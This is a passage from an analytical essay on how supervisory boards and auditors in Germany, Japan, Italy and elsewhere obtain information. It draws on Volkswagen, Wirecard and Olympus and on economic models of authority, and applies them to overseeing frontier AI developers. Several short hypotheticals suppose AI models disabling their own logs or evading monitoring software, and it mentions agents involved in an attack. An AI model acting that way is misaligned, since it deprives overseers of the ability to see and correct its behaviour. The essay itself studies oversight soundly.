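Researchers in the United States measured unexpectedly high emissions in 2014. That May, a memo about them went into chief executive Martin Winterkorn's weekend reading. Volkswagen later said it had no record of whether he had noticed it. Winterkorn attended a meeting on 27 July 2015 where managers discussed the diesel problem. The company admitted to American regulators on 3 September that it had used the software, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made this public on 18 September.

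The supervisory board apparently found out from that announcement. Board member Olaf Lies was the economy minister of Lower Saxony, a German state that holds a fifth of Volkswagen's votes. He said afterwards that the board had learned of the problem when the media did. If he was right, managers had confessed to a foreign regulator 15 days before most of their supervisors heard about it.

Section 90 requires managers to tell the chair about important events, and this one plainly qualified. In its defence against investors, who had also not been told, Volkswagen argued that its managers had expected a manageable fine. That may be true. Managers who misjudge how serious a problem is will also get wrong whether they have to report it.

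Ferdinand Piëch, who had chaired the supervisory board until April 2015, later gave prosecutors a different account. He said he had heard about a possible problem in the United States that February and had warned several leading board members in March. They denied it, and nobody has publicly proved his account. If Piëch was right, any of those members could have demanded a report, but they lacked the will to follow up his warning.

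On the better-supported account, the supervisory board had the right to ask questions but lacked truthful reports. At the end of 2014, Volkswagen recalled nearly 500,000 diesel cars in the United States, and any member could have demanded a full explanation. But car makers often recall vehicles, and some of the people who would have helped draft the answer were hiding the cause. A right to question engineers would have helped only a member who had a reason to ask about emissions and knew which engineers to call.

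The board's lack of independence may also have mattered, since the Porsche and Piëch families, the state and the workforce held most of the seats and all wanted Volkswagen to sell cars. But there is little evidence that this stopped members from asking questions they would otherwise have asked.

The supervisory board was much more active once the facts were public. Winterkorn resigned within a week. The supervisory board hired outside lawyers, and in 2021 it concluded that from 27 July 2015 onwards he had failed to find out promptly and fully what had happened. It claimed damages from him, and he has denied wrongdoing.

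### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, joined Germany's main share index in 2018 and collapsed less than two years later. It reported large profits from partner companies in Asia and the Middle East, which supposedly processed card payments for it and left its share of the money in trust accounts.

The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts for years, but the supervisory board did not set up an audit committee until 2019. Tina Kleingarn, a former investment banker, had left the board at the end of 2017 after about a year and a half, unhappy with the company's governance.

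In October 2019, the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that much of the partner business was invented. The supervisory board then hired KPMG to conduct a special audit, which section 111(2) allows. KPMG mainly examined whether the partners' customers, payments and revenue for 2016 to 2018 were real.

KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm whether the revenue existed. Wirecard's partners had not cooperated, and the company had delivered some documents late and others not at all. The evidence for about €1 billion in trust accounts was inadequate. Six days before the report came out, management told investors that KPMG had found no proof of manipulated accounts.

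Thomas Eichelmann had become chair of the supervisory board only that January. In May, the board reduced the responsibilities of the chief executive, Markus Braun, and added a compliance seat to the management board, but it left Braun in office. The obstruction that KPMG described would have given the supervisory board a respectable case for dismissing him, though its members may have feared that a court would disagree or that the company wouldn't survive his departure.

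On 18 June, the company's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the accounts because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion existed. The money was supposed to be in two Philippine banks, but both said the documents were false. Braun resigned on 19 June. Wirecard soon conceded that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency on 25 June. Braun has denied fraud.

In June 2021, a committee of inquiry of the German parliament criticised EY, the public authorities and the supervisory board, which had not controlled the managers effectively. Joachim Hennrichs, a law professor at Cologne who wrote for the Audit Committee Institute while the inquiry was under way, blamed the scandal on personal failures and unusually determined criminals more than on the rules for supervisory boards and auditors. He thought that the state's system for checking accounts had failed more fundamentally.

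Hennrichs also sees a conflict of interest in supervisory boards generally. Members help approve the accounts each year, so if they uncover a fraud that has lasted several years, they also expose their own mistakes. Many members are former managers or know the current ones well. In the same issue, Anne d'Arcy, a professor who studies corporate governance, rejects the idea that Wirecard's supervisory board failed because it was small. She writes that a small board can be competent if it has a critical attitude and organises its work well.

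Wirecard's supervisory board mainly lacked truthful records. For years it also lacked the will to test them, since it could have commissioned a special audit long before October 2019. More access to the company's files would not have been enough, because they contained false documents. Bank employees could have said whether the money existed, but section 111(2) covers the company's own books and assets, and outsiders such as Wirecard's partners could refuse to cooperate with KPMG.

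Wirecard and Volkswagen are famous failures, so they can't show how often supervisory boards succeed. Oxford Law Blogs calls German experience with supervisory boards "more or less satisfactory", while acknowledging the deficiencies at Wirecard.

### What the 2021 reform changed

Germany responded to Wirecard with a law to strengthen the integrity of its financial markets (FISG). The law requires banks, insurers and companies with securities on a regulated market to have an audit committee. Their supervisory boards must each include one expert in accounting and another in auditing.

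The reform also settled part of the dispute over questioning employees. Under section 107(4), every member of the audit committee may now get information directly from the heads of the departments responsible for the committee's subjects, which include accounting, internal controls, risk management and internal audit. The member asks through the committee's chair, who must share the answer with the whole committee. Managers can't veto the request, but the committee must tell them about it promptly.

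The government's draft gave this right only to the committee's chair. Under the final version, an ordinary member can start an inquiry, although a reluctant chair could still delay it. The *Leitfaden für Prüfungsausschüsse* (2023), a guide for audit committees, already treats department heads as a normal source of information, alongside the auditor and the management board. It also notes that committees must ask the right questions.

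A head of internal audit can now answer those questions without a manager's permission. But she still works for the managers, who will soon learn that she has spoken to the committee. The law does not require the committee to speak to her alone or protect her career if her answer is unwelcome.

The right also covers only heads of department. At Volkswagen, engine developers understood the software best, and the audit committee couldn't have used section 107(4) to question them. The head of a product-testing laboratory might not qualify either, unless the company treated testing as part of risk management. The rule doesn't apply to private companies with no listed securities, unless they are banks or insurers.

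While the law was still a draft, Poelzig warned that granting the right only to the audit committee might imply that nobody else had it. She wanted to extend it to the entire supervisory board, while Hennrichs and Hopt wanted to extend it to the board's chair. Section 107(4) mentions neither, so it is still disputed whether anyone outside the audit committee has the right.

Supervisory boards can also speak more freely with the company's outside auditor. Under section 109, managers stay out of a meeting that the auditor attends as an expert, unless the supervisory board or committee considers their presence necessary. Peter Hommelhoff, a law professor and former KPMG partner, had wanted to go further and have auditors notify both managers and the audit committee in writing as soon as they suspected an irregularity. He wrote that auditors who raise such suspicions often lose the client, so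 he also wanted them to send the warning to the regulator if the company then proposed a different auditor.

### Employees on the supervisory board

Many German supervisory boards include employees, who can hear from colleagues without relying on section 107(4). Employees fill a third of the seats at companies with more than 500 workers in Germany and half at those with more than 2,000. At the larger companies, the chair normally comes from the shareholders' side and has a second vote to break a tie.

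Lawmakers gave workers these seats mainly so that they could influence decisions that affect them, but the seats also help information reach the supervisory board. An employee representative can hear in the canteen that a project is in trouble, then use section 90 to demand a report on it. The dispute over questioning employees hardly affects her because she doesn't have to summon anyone. Her duty of secrecy generally doesn't stop her from bringing a colleague's concern to the supervisory board, but it does stop her from telling the colleague the confidential answer.

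Employee representation on the board didn't help at Volkswagen. Ten of the 20 members represented employees, and when the emissions scandal broke, the acting chair was Berthold Huber, a former head of the metalworkers' union. Within days, Bernd Osterloh, a board member who led the works council, which represents Volkswagen's employees, wrote to staff that the company needed a climate in which people could raise problems openly with their superiors. Evidently it hadn't had one, and engineers who were afraid to tell a superior would have had little reason to tell a works council member.

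Wirecard had no employee representatives on its supervisory board, but having them might not have exposed the fraud. The best-known whistleblower, Pav Gill, was a company lawyer in Singapore who took his evidence to journalists. Only workers in Germany elect employee representatives, so Gill wouldn't have had a vote and might not have known whom to call.

Critics of employee representation argue that it makes supervisory boards too large and too divided for candid discussion. The law sets their size at 12, 16 or 20 members at companies where employees hold half the seats. Managers may hesitate to tell a board of 20 that they are thinking of closing a factory when some members represent its workers. Shareholder representatives may not want to criticise managers in front of employee representatives. The two sides commonly meet separately before the full board meets, so the full meeting can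 become a formality.

Hopt (2005), in *Panel remarks*, argued more broadly that giving employees half the seats slows decisions, leads companies to muddle through economic difficulties and weakens responsibility to shareholders. The chairs of some large companies defended the system, but he gave this little weight because he thought management and the workforce often shared an interest in it. If so, employee representatives may be too close to managers to press them for bad news. Researchers disagree about the overall effects of employee representation.

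A supervisory board can partly remedy the problem of candour by discussing sensitive matters in a small committee. Under section 109(2), the supervisory board's chair can exclude members who don't belong to the committee from its meetings. The committee must report regularly to the full supervisory board, but the excluded members then depend on a summary, much as the supervisory board depends on summaries from managers.

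Employee representatives are probably most useful when many workers know about a problem and would benefit from solving it, as with dangerous machinery in a factory. They are less likely to help when only a few specialists know, or when exposing the problem would threaten the jobs of the people who elected them, and both were true of the diesel software.

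## How do other countries equip monitors who cannot give orders?

A German supervisory board can dismiss a manager, but a member who suspects a problem needs her colleagues' agreement to inspect the company's files. In Japan, each company auditor can search the records and question staff without the other auditors' agreement, but the auditors can't dismiss the chief executive, even if they all agree.

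### Japan's company auditors

A traditional Japanese company has a board of directors, many of them executives, and a separate group of company auditors, or *kansayaku*. An outside accounting firm audits the accounts, while the company auditors check how the directors do their jobs. They attend board meetings but have no vote. *The Olympus Scandal and Corporate Governance Reform* (Aronson, 2012) notes that no English term fully describes them.

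Japan's *Companies Act* (2005, translated by Japanese Law Translation) lets an auditor demand a report from any director or employee at any time and investigate the company's business and finances herself. She can also investigate its subsidiaries, which may refuse only on justifiable grounds. The company must pay her expenses unless it proves they were unnecessary.

Large listed companies that keep this system have at least three auditors, at least half of them outsiders, who form their own board. This board can set a common audit policy, but under Article 390 it can't prevent an individual auditor from using her powers, so a majority can't stop a colleague from investigating a problem they would rather not know about.

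Some information reaches the auditors without their asking. Executive directors must report on their work at least every three months, at board meetings that the auditors attend. Under Article 357, any director who discovers a fact likely to cause the company substantial harm must report it to the auditors immediately. Each director owes this duty personally, so a finance director can't leave it to the chief executive. But the duty covers only harm to the company, and employees who aren't directors don't owe it, so if only an engineer knows about a dangerous defect, Article 357 doesn't require anyone to report it.

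An auditor who finds misconduct must tell the board, and can call a board meeting herself if the directors don't arrange one promptly. If a director is breaking the law or the company's articles in a way that threatens substantial harm, the auditor can demand that the director stop and can ask a court for an injunction. At these companies, shareholders can make the same demand only if the harm would be irreparable.

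The injunction is much less useful against a decision that is lawful but reckless. An auditor could argue that the director had breached his duty of care, but judges generally leave business decisions to directors. Aronson also found that company auditors concentrated on whether employees obeyed the law rather than on how well the chief executive ran the company.

Auditors have some protection from the directors they monitor. They serve four-year terms, compared with two years for directors, and shareholders need a two-thirds majority to dismiss them. Directors need the existing auditors' consent to nominate a new auditor, but in practice management usually suggests the candidate.

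### Olympus

Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and medical devices, hid more than $1.5 billion in investment losses for about 20 years, under three successive presidents who had all come from the small finance office that managed the investments. The company first sold its bad assets, at their original price, to entities that it secretly controlled and financed. When accounting rules later changed, it overpaid for four companies and for advice on the deals, and used the excess to cover the losses.

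Aronson writes that nobody disclosed the losses to the board. But Tech Wire Asia's *Probe finds elaborate cover-up at ‘rotten’ Olympus* reports that the company's outside investigators said other board members knew about the cover-up. Both accounts can be true if those members learned of it privately. A director who knew should have told the company auditors under Article 357, but that meant reporting a president who, in practice, decided who sat on the board.

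The company auditors had a good chance to investigate in 2009, when Olympus's accounting firm, KPMG Azsa, questioned more than $600 million in advisory fees and other payments connected with the takeovers. According to Accounting Today's *Olympus Tries to Clean up Its Accounting*, Olympus hired an outside expert who approved the payments, KPMG signed off on the accounts, and a week later the company switched to Ernst & Young. At the time, directors needed the company auditors' consent to propose a new accounting firm. The company auditors could have asked KPMG about its concerns and then refused consent, and any one of them could have questioned the finance office.

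Michael Woodford, an Englishman who had worked for Olympus for 30 years, became its president in April 2011. He began asking about the acquisitions after a small magazine, Facta, wrote about them. The board dismissed him that October without investigating his concerns. GlobalCapital's *Olympus fraud reflects poorly on Japan’s governance* summarises the investigators' report, which criticised the company auditors as strongly as the directors.

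One of the auditors, Hideo Yamada, had taken part in the scheme. He had worked at Olympus since 1963 and became a full-time auditor only in June 2011, according to UBC Wiki, a site for university coursework. Olympus had therefore put someone who helped hide the losses in a position to look for them.

Japanese law requires at least one full-time auditor, and companies often choose a veteran employee. A veteran knows which office to visit and whom to ask, but may be loyal to former colleagues. An outside auditor is freer to be suspicious but has less time and fewer contacts. Aronson recommends combining the insiders' access to information with the outsiders' independence. That makes sense only if the insiders are willing to share what they know, and at least one insider at Olympus had good reason to withhold it.

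A 2014 amendment strengthened one of the powers that the auditors had failed to use. Company auditors themselves now choose the accounting firm that shareholders vote on.

### Japan's alternative boards

Foreign investors had long wanted Japanese companies to have independent directors who could vote against a chief executive. Since 2003, large companies have been able to replace their auditors with three board committees, for nominations, audit and pay, each with a majority of outside directors. Aronson found that only 2.2% of listed companies had done so.

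The 2014 amendment added a compromise, the audit and supervisory committee. Monolith Law Office, a Japanese law firm, says the aim was to attract foreign investment and remove a "governance discount", the lower value investors put on companies whose governance they mistrust. The committee has at least three members, most of them outsiders. All members are full directors, so they can vote on removing the chief executive. The committee can also give shareholders its opinion on the election and pay of the other directors.

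However, its members lose the right to investigate alone. Only members whom the committee appoints for the purpose can demand reports or inspect the business, and they must follow the committee's resolutions. A lone sceptic would gain a vote but could lose access to the files she needed to persuade others to vote with her. She would still have the right to demand that a director stop an unlawful and harmful act, but she might not find out about it.

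More than a thousand listed companies have adopted the new form. This is weak evidence that it works better, because a company under pressure to recruit outside directors could give its outside auditors seats on the board instead. A vote doesn't guarantee independence either. Toshiba, which adopted the three-committee form in 2003, admitted in 2015 that it had overstated its profits for years. A former chief financial officer had chaired its audit committee.

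### Italy's statutory auditors

Most Italian companies have a board of directors and a separate board of statutory auditors, the *collegio sindacale*. As in Japan, the auditors attend board meetings without a vote. *Companies limited by shares*, a set of University of Trieste lecture slides, describes their task as checking whether management is lawful, not whether its decisions are wise.

Each auditor can inspect the company at any time, without the others' permission. The auditors as a body can also request information from the directors, and executives with delegated powers must report to them at least every six months. The auditors meet at least every 90 days, according to slides by Gabassi for a company law course at Trieste, and an auditor who misses two board meetings in a year without good reason loses her seat. They must evaluate their findings jointly, but a dissenting auditor can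 have her objection recorded.

An auditor may bring assistants, but the directors can refuse to show the assistants confidential information. This would be a serious problem at a company whose important records are technical, because an accountant would struggle to interpret them alone.

Italian auditors have a stronger route to court than Japanese ones. XLNC's *The functions of Italy’s Collegio sindacale*, a guide from a network of accounting firms, explains that they can report management to the court on reasonable suspicion of serious irregularities that could harm the company. A German supervisory board, by contrast, needs evidence of a grave cause to dismiss a manager. The Italian court can order its own inspection and, in the most serious cases, replace the directors with an administrator. Shareholders can also petition the court, but Gabassi notes that they must hold a tenth of the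 capital, or a twentieth at a listed company.

The auditors can also call a shareholders' meeting over serious misconduct, challenge the board's resolutions and sue directors for damages. They can be liable themselves if they neglect their duties, although since 2025 Italy has capped what they owe at a multiple of their annual pay unless they acted deliberately.

A petition to a court could easily frighten a company's lenders and customers, so even a conscientious auditor may wait for better evidence than the law requires. Parmalat's statutory auditors didn't expose the fraud there. The Italian dairy company collapsed in December 2003 after a bank said that an account supposedly holding nearly €4 billion did not exist. Like Wirecard's supervisory board, the auditors had the right to investigate but relied on false documents.

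### French, Dutch and European companies

French companies can choose between one board and two. Under the two-tier option, the management board must report to the supervisory board at least once a quarter. The supervisory board can carry out checks at any time of the year and obtain any document it considers useful. The company needs the supervisory board's approval to guarantee others' debts and to enter into any other transaction listed in its articles. The supervisory board can dismiss managers only if the articles allow it, and otherwise has to ask the shareholders.

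In the Netherlands, a company's managers must give its supervisory board the information it needs in good time. At least once a year, they must describe the company's strategy, main risks and control systems to the board in writing. The country's corporate governance code lets the supervisory board obtain information from the company's officers and outside advisers, but listed companies may depart from the code if they explain why. Supervisory boards can normally suspend managers and, at many large companies, dismiss them.

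Since 2013, a Dutch company's supervisory board has also been able to ask the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised court in Amsterdam, to order an inquiry into the company. The court can suspend managers during the inquiry. This could help a board that has serious doubts but can't get straight answers.

The regulation on European Companies (SEs) requires management to report to the supervisory board at least every three months, and to promptly report events likely to have an appreciable effect on the company. This information goes to the whole supervisory board, whereas under Germany's ordinary rules, urgent news goes to the chair first. Every member may examine whatever management submits, so the chair can't lawfully withhold a report from the other members.

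The supervisory board of a European company (SE) can arrange any investigation it needs, but the EU regulation doesn't give that power to individual members. Each country decides whether a single member can demand information from management. As in Germany, the board can block listed types of transactions but can't manage the company.

### China's audit committees

Chinese law used to require companies of any size to have supervisors as well as directors. Supervisors could examine the finances, attend board meetings and propose dismissals, but they couldn't dismiss anyone. Many were employees or officials whose careers depended on the people they supervised, and researchers widely judged supervisors to be weak.

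China's 2023 Company Law, in force since July 2024, lets a company transfer the supervisory board's powers to an audit committee of directors. At a company that issues shares to the public, the committee must have at least three members, most of whom hold no other position at the company. The securities regulator told listed companies to make the change by the start of 2026.

Committee members can now vote on replacing the chief executive, which supervisors couldn't do. But they also vote on the strategy they are supposed to check. A controlling shareholder who chose compliant supervisors can also choose compliant directors. The change is too recent to show whether committee members find out more than supervisors did.

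### What Germany lacks

The table compares the rights of these monitors under the law. Companies can often add to them in their articles.

| Monitor | Reports due without asking | Access to records | Access to staff | Rights of a single member | Power to block or dismiss | Recourse to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German supervisory board | Yearly and quarterly; important events to the chair | Yes, as a board | Audit committee members may ask certain department heads | Demand a report to the whole board | Blocks listed transactions; dismisses for grave cause | Sues managers for damages |
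| Japanese company auditors | Quarterly at board meetings; threatened serious harm immediately | Yes, at any time | Any employee | Investigate alone; demand that a director stop | Neither | Injunction against unlawful, harmful acts; lawsuits against directors |
| Japanese audit and supervisory committee | Same as company auditors | Yes, through members it appoints | Any employee, through those members | Vote as a director; demand that a director stop | Members vote on removing the chief executive | Same as company auditors |
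| Italian statutory auditors | At least every six months | Yes, at any time | No express right in the Civil Code | Inspect alone | Neither | Petition over suspected serious irregularities; lawsuits against directors |
| French supervisory board | At least quarterly | Yes, as a board | No express right | Few beyond a vote on the supervisory board | Blocks guarantees and listed transactions; dismisses if the articles allow | No special route |
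| Dutch supervisory board | Information in good time; strategy and risks yearly | Depends largely on the articles | Company officers, under the governance code | Few beyond a vote on the supervisory board | Suspends managers; at many large companies also dismisses them and blocks listed decisions | Petition for an inquiry |
| SE supervisory board | At least quarterly; significant events promptly | Yes, as a board | No express right | See all reports; demand information if national law allows | Blocks listed transactions; usually dismisses managers | Depends on national law |
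| Chinese audit committee | Depends on company rules | Yes, as a committee | Directors and senior managers | Vote as a director | Members vote on removing managers | Sues managers when qualifying shareholders ask |

The main gap in Germany's system is that individual supervisory board members have no right to investigate on their own. A Japanese or Italian auditor can investigate a suspicion even if none of her colleagues share it. Japanese auditors can also question junior staff, and Japan's Companies Act does not require them to suspect serious misconduct first. Japanese and Italian auditors attend the meetings where directors make decisions, whereas German supervisory board members have no right to attend the management board's meetings.

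A German supervisory board also has no equivalent of the Italian petition or the Dutch inquiry, which bring in a judge before the facts are established. It has less need of one because it can dismiss managers itself. By contrast, a Japanese company auditor who discovers what directors have hidden may still have to persuade those directors to act.

There is little good evidence on how well any of these rights work. Olympus, Parmalat, Volkswagen and Wirecard are famous because their monitors failed. When an auditor persuades a director to drop an unlawful plan, the public seldom hears about it. Comparing Japanese companies with different types of boards doesn't solve this problem, because the companies chose their own type. A company with something to hide would presumably choose the monitors it feared least.

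## Does the power to give orders help or hinder a board in learning the facts?

A Japanese company auditor can question anyone in the company, but she can't order the chief executive to change course. If she could, he would find it harder to ignore her findings, but he might also be more careful about what he lets her find out.

One argument holds that information changes nothing unless the person who has it can act on it. If a trustee who cannot give orders learns that a model has been turning off its own logs, she can write to management, but management is free to do nothing. Staff notice when warnings have no effect, and an engineer who is thinking of risking her job to report a hazard would presumably rather tell someone who can stop it.

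The opposite argument is that managers may be slowest to warn the boards with the most power to act. A manager loses little by telling an adviser about a hazard, because he can ignore the advice, but if he tells a board that can halt a training run, he may lose the run. For example, OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive, yet former directors say he often left them uninformed.

Economists have modeled parts of both arguments. In their models, whether power helps or hinders a board depends mainly on how far managers and directors want the same things and on what directors can find out without the managers' help.

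### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A board with full formal authority may still approve whatever management proposes because it knows too little to choose anything better, which leaves real authority with management.

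Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the managers below it. The two can carry out one of several projects or none, and the projects look identical until someone investigates. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. She can expect αB if his favourite goes ahead, and he can expect βb if hers does. α and β measure how far their interests overlap. Both are above 0 and at most 1, and at 1 the two want the same thing.

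Each of them decides how hard to investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Raising either probability takes costly effort. If the principal has formal authority and is informed, she picks her favourite. If she is uninformed, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. The agent's expected payoff is therefore:

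Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of his effort

His own research (e) benefits him only when the principal is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E. The better informed she is, the less reason he has to investigate. If he had formal authority, she couldn't overrule him, so his research would benefit him more often. Suppose β is 0.4 and she is informed half the time. Raising his chance of learning the facts by one percentage point is then worth 0.5% of b to him if she decides, and 0.8% if he does.

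A board's power to give orders can reduce what anyone in the company knows, even if nobody hides anything. At an AI developer, for example, a manager who expects the board to halt a model over a bad test result has less reason to run the test.

Aghion and Tirole also ask when an agent would share something he already knows that would make the principal's own investigation easier. If she can overrule him, he gains from telling her only when β, what he would get if she chose, is greater than e, his chance of learning enough to get his own way. If β is 0.4 and e is 0.7, he keeps quiet. An agent with formal authority can safely help her investigate, and her findings are useful to him if his own research fails.

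In theory, managers tell a board more if it can't overrule them, provided the two sides' interests are far enough apart. This is good support for the view that power hinders learning, but Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate may share more than an independent agent would if interests are close and sharing information takes some effort. They also doubt that an independent agent would always gain from sharing in a richer model, such as one in which he responds to money.

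### How a board can use its power to learn

The basic model assumes that the principal prefers the agent's favourite project to none, so she can reasonably approve it without knowing much. That assumption fits poorly when the project is an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the projects would seriously harm the principal. She can then refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project. This works only with what they call hard information, which she can verify once she has it.

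A safety committee with a consent right could do the same by refusing to approve a release until it had seen the test logs it couldn't get by asking. But it could do this only for decisions that need its consent, which may not include internal deployment.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. There, more checking makes people behave better. Failing to report a hazard could fit either kind of model. If a company has no rule about what to report, a manager who leaves out a strange test result is making a judgement, and a board that second-guesses him may discourage him from looking for such results. If a rule requires him to report every run in which a model disables its logs, both sides know that leaving one out is wrong, and checking should deter it.

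Their advice on who should hold formal authority is also hard to apply to frontier AI. They would leave decisions to the agent when the work is so new that the principal has little experience of it, which describes the training of frontier models. But they would have the principal keep decisions that matter greatly to her or that she can't trust the agent to make, and they note that a manager's preferred choice tends to be worse for the whole company when much of the burden falls on others. They also treat full delegation as a mistake when the agent could impose a disastrous choice. The reasons for keeping authority seem much stronger for decisions about dangerous models, since a board can hire people with experience but can't undo a catastrophe.

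A board may also lose real authority because it is busy or rushed. Aghion and Tirole show that a company that wants initiative from its managers does best to give their superior more to supervise than she can handle, so that she can't interfere too often. Part-time directors are overloaded in this way whether or not anyone intended it. When a decision is urgent, the superior investigates only briefly before approving it. A manager with a project she would dislike might therefore delay proposing it, although the delay could make her suspicious.

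A principal who deals with many agents can reassure them by building a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. If a safety committee halted work only over serious hazards, managers would have less to fear from reporting small ones, and a pattern of small hazards is often worth knowing about. The reputation would do little to encourage managers to report serious hazards.

### Friendly boards

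Aghion and Tirole write about organisations in general. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) applies similar reasoning to a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he tells the directors things they don't know about the company, they can give him better advice. But they will also monitor him more intensively, and he would rather keep control of decisions. More independent directors monitor more strictly, so he has more to lose by confiding in them.

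Shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management. A friendly board monitors less, but the chief executive shares information with it and gets good advice in return. A highly independent board might monitor well if it had the facts, but the chief executive may not provide them.

Adams and Ferreira also compare one-tier and two-tier systems. If one body advises and a separate body monitors, the chief executive can speak freely to his advisers without giving his monitors material to use against him. Shareholders can then make the monitoring board as independent as they like without losing the benefits of advice. German supervisory boards don't fully separate the two roles, since they also advise managers.

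The argument is persuasive for questions on which a chief executive wants help, such as whether to buy a competitor. It is less persuasive for hazards, because he may not want advice about one he hopes to ignore. Separation also works only if the advisers don't tell the monitors what they hear, so the chief executive gets better advice but the monitors are no better informed. An AI developer that copied this design would still need another way to inform its safety committee. A friendly board, by contrast, may hear about a hazard but fail to act on it.

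### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A manager knows that a model sometimes evades the software that monitors it. If he tells a board that can order a halt (a directive board), it stops the work and he loses 10. An advisory board persuades management to stop only one time in five, so he loses 2 on average by telling it. If he hides the hazard, the board discovers it in time with probability q, and he then loses 30 in total in pay and reputation. He chooses the option that loses him less on average.

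| Probability of discovery (q) | Average cost of concealment | Does he tell the directive board? | Hazards it stops | Does he tell the advisory board? | Hazards it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | No | 5% | No | 1% |
| 0.1 | 3 | No | 10% | Yes | 20% |
| 0.2 | 6 | No | 20% | Yes | 20% |
| 0.4 | 12 | Yes | 100% | Yes | 20% |

At q = 0.2, the manager loses 6 on average by concealing a hazard. He would lose 2 by telling the advisory board and 10 by telling the directive board, so he tells only the advisory board. The advisory board hears about every hazard and stops a fifth of them. The directive board hears nothing from him and stops only the fifth of hazards it discovers itself. Both boards therefore stop 20% of hazards, although the advisory board is far better informed.

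At q = 0.4, he loses 12 on average by concealing a hazard, so he reports it to either board. The directive board now stops every hazard, while the advisory board still stops only 20% of them.

The manager starts telling the advisory board about hazards once q exceeds 1/15 (about 0.07), and the directive board once q exceeds 1/3. The advisory board stops more hazards than the directive board only when q is between 1/15 and 0.2. From 0.2 to 1/3, the directive board stops more, even though the manager still hides hazards from it.

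Power and independent access therefore reinforce each other. Giving the advisory board the power to order a halt achieves nothing if q is 0.2, because the manager stops disclosing hazards, but raises the share of hazards it stops from 20% to 100% if q is 0.4. Doubling q from 0.2 to 0.4 achieves nothing for the advisory board but makes the directive board five times as effective. At q = 0.2, doubling the penalty for concealment to 60 would have the same effect on the manager's decision as doubling q, provided that someone was willing to impose the penalty.

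The example assumes that the manager already knows about the hazard. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's leaders apparently didn't grasp what their agents were doing, so no penalty for concealment could have made them report it. A large penalty might even encourage managers to avoid learning about hazards, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

The example also assumes a fixed probability of discovery, but in a real company it would probably depend on the board's power. Managers might hide things more carefully from a board that can give orders, but staff might be more willing to tip it off. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

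The example also assumes that every hazard is real. In practice, a directive board that halted work over each report would stop a lot of harmless work, and managers would become even less willing to report. The example assumes too that the manager loses 30 whichever board discovers his concealment. A German supervisory board could impose such a penalty by dismissing him, but a purely advisory panel would need somebody else to punish him. The example also leaves out that many managers would report a serious hazard because they thought it was right.

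### How often do boards overrule managers?

The main studies of boards test parts of this reasoning, but none of them measures how much managers withhold. Researchers rarely see inside a boardroom, but *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) draws on uncensored minutes from 11 Israeli companies. The state owned all of nine companies and about half of the other two. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read a year of minutes from each company, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. They classified 2,459 items by hand, of which 1,422 were decisions and the rest were updates.

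About two-thirds of the items concerned supervision. Management gave directors a single option in 99% of cases, and directors disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or in part, in only 2.5%. They asked for more information or a later update on 8% of items and took some initiative on 8.1%, sometimes just by changing a few details of a lease. Directors did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings, so Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe them as active monitors.

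These were one-tier boards that chose their chief executives and hardly ever voted against them. The boards may have lacked the information to disagree, or the chief executives may have proposed only what they expected the board to accept. Aghion and Tirole warn, when discussing how to measure real authority, that counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates misses the proposals they never make. A board that overrules managers once in 40 votes may be weak, or managers may respect it so much that it rarely needs to overrule them.

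The single options are more worrying for oversight. A board with the power to give orders can order managers to pursue an alternative, but directors who see only one proposal have to think of the alternative themselves. The minutes also can't show what the managers left out. The chief executive attended almost every meeting, even though Israeli law barred him from sitting on these boards, so directors could seldom ask staff about him in a formal meeting without him present.

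Some of the study's limits are particular to Israel. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting and had no financial stake in the company's performance. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think these boards were similar to other boards, partly because interviews with American directors describe similar behaviour. They also acknowledge that the minutes leave out conversations between meetings. In at least two cases, the minutes showed that a board had forced out its chief executive, which public information had not shown. Boards may therefore use their strongest power more often than outsiders realise.

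### When outside directors know too little

The most useful evidence on information comes from the United States, where lawmakers and stock exchanges changed the membership of many boards at once. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to have only independent directors, and the main exchanges then required a majority of independent directors on the whole board. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this difference to estimate how outsiders affect company performance.

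It is normally hard to tell, because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may appoint independent directors to reassure investors, and a simple comparison of companies with and without such directors would then make the directors look harmful. Companies required by a new law to appoint them provide a fairer test.

The researchers also estimated how hard it was for an outsider to understand each company, using financial analysts' earnings forecasts. If few analysts followed a company, or their forecasts were inaccurate or far apart, the researchers assumed that outside directors would struggle to understand it too.

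On average, adding outside directors made no difference to performance, but performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily understand and got worse at companies that they couldn't. A 2007 draft of the study, based on 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005, gives the size of these effects for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between companies, in the share of outside directors. The published figures may differ.

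| Measure of performance | Companies that are easy to understand | Companies that are hard to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | 1.6 percentage points higher | 2.2 percentage points lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the value of assets) | 11% higher | 17.8% lower |

American boards can give orders, so this is evidence about what happens when people with power lack information. They apparently do worse than insiders would have. A frontier AI developer is presumably hard for outsiders to understand, though analysts' forecasts measure how predictable its earnings are, not how well a director can interpret a test of its models.

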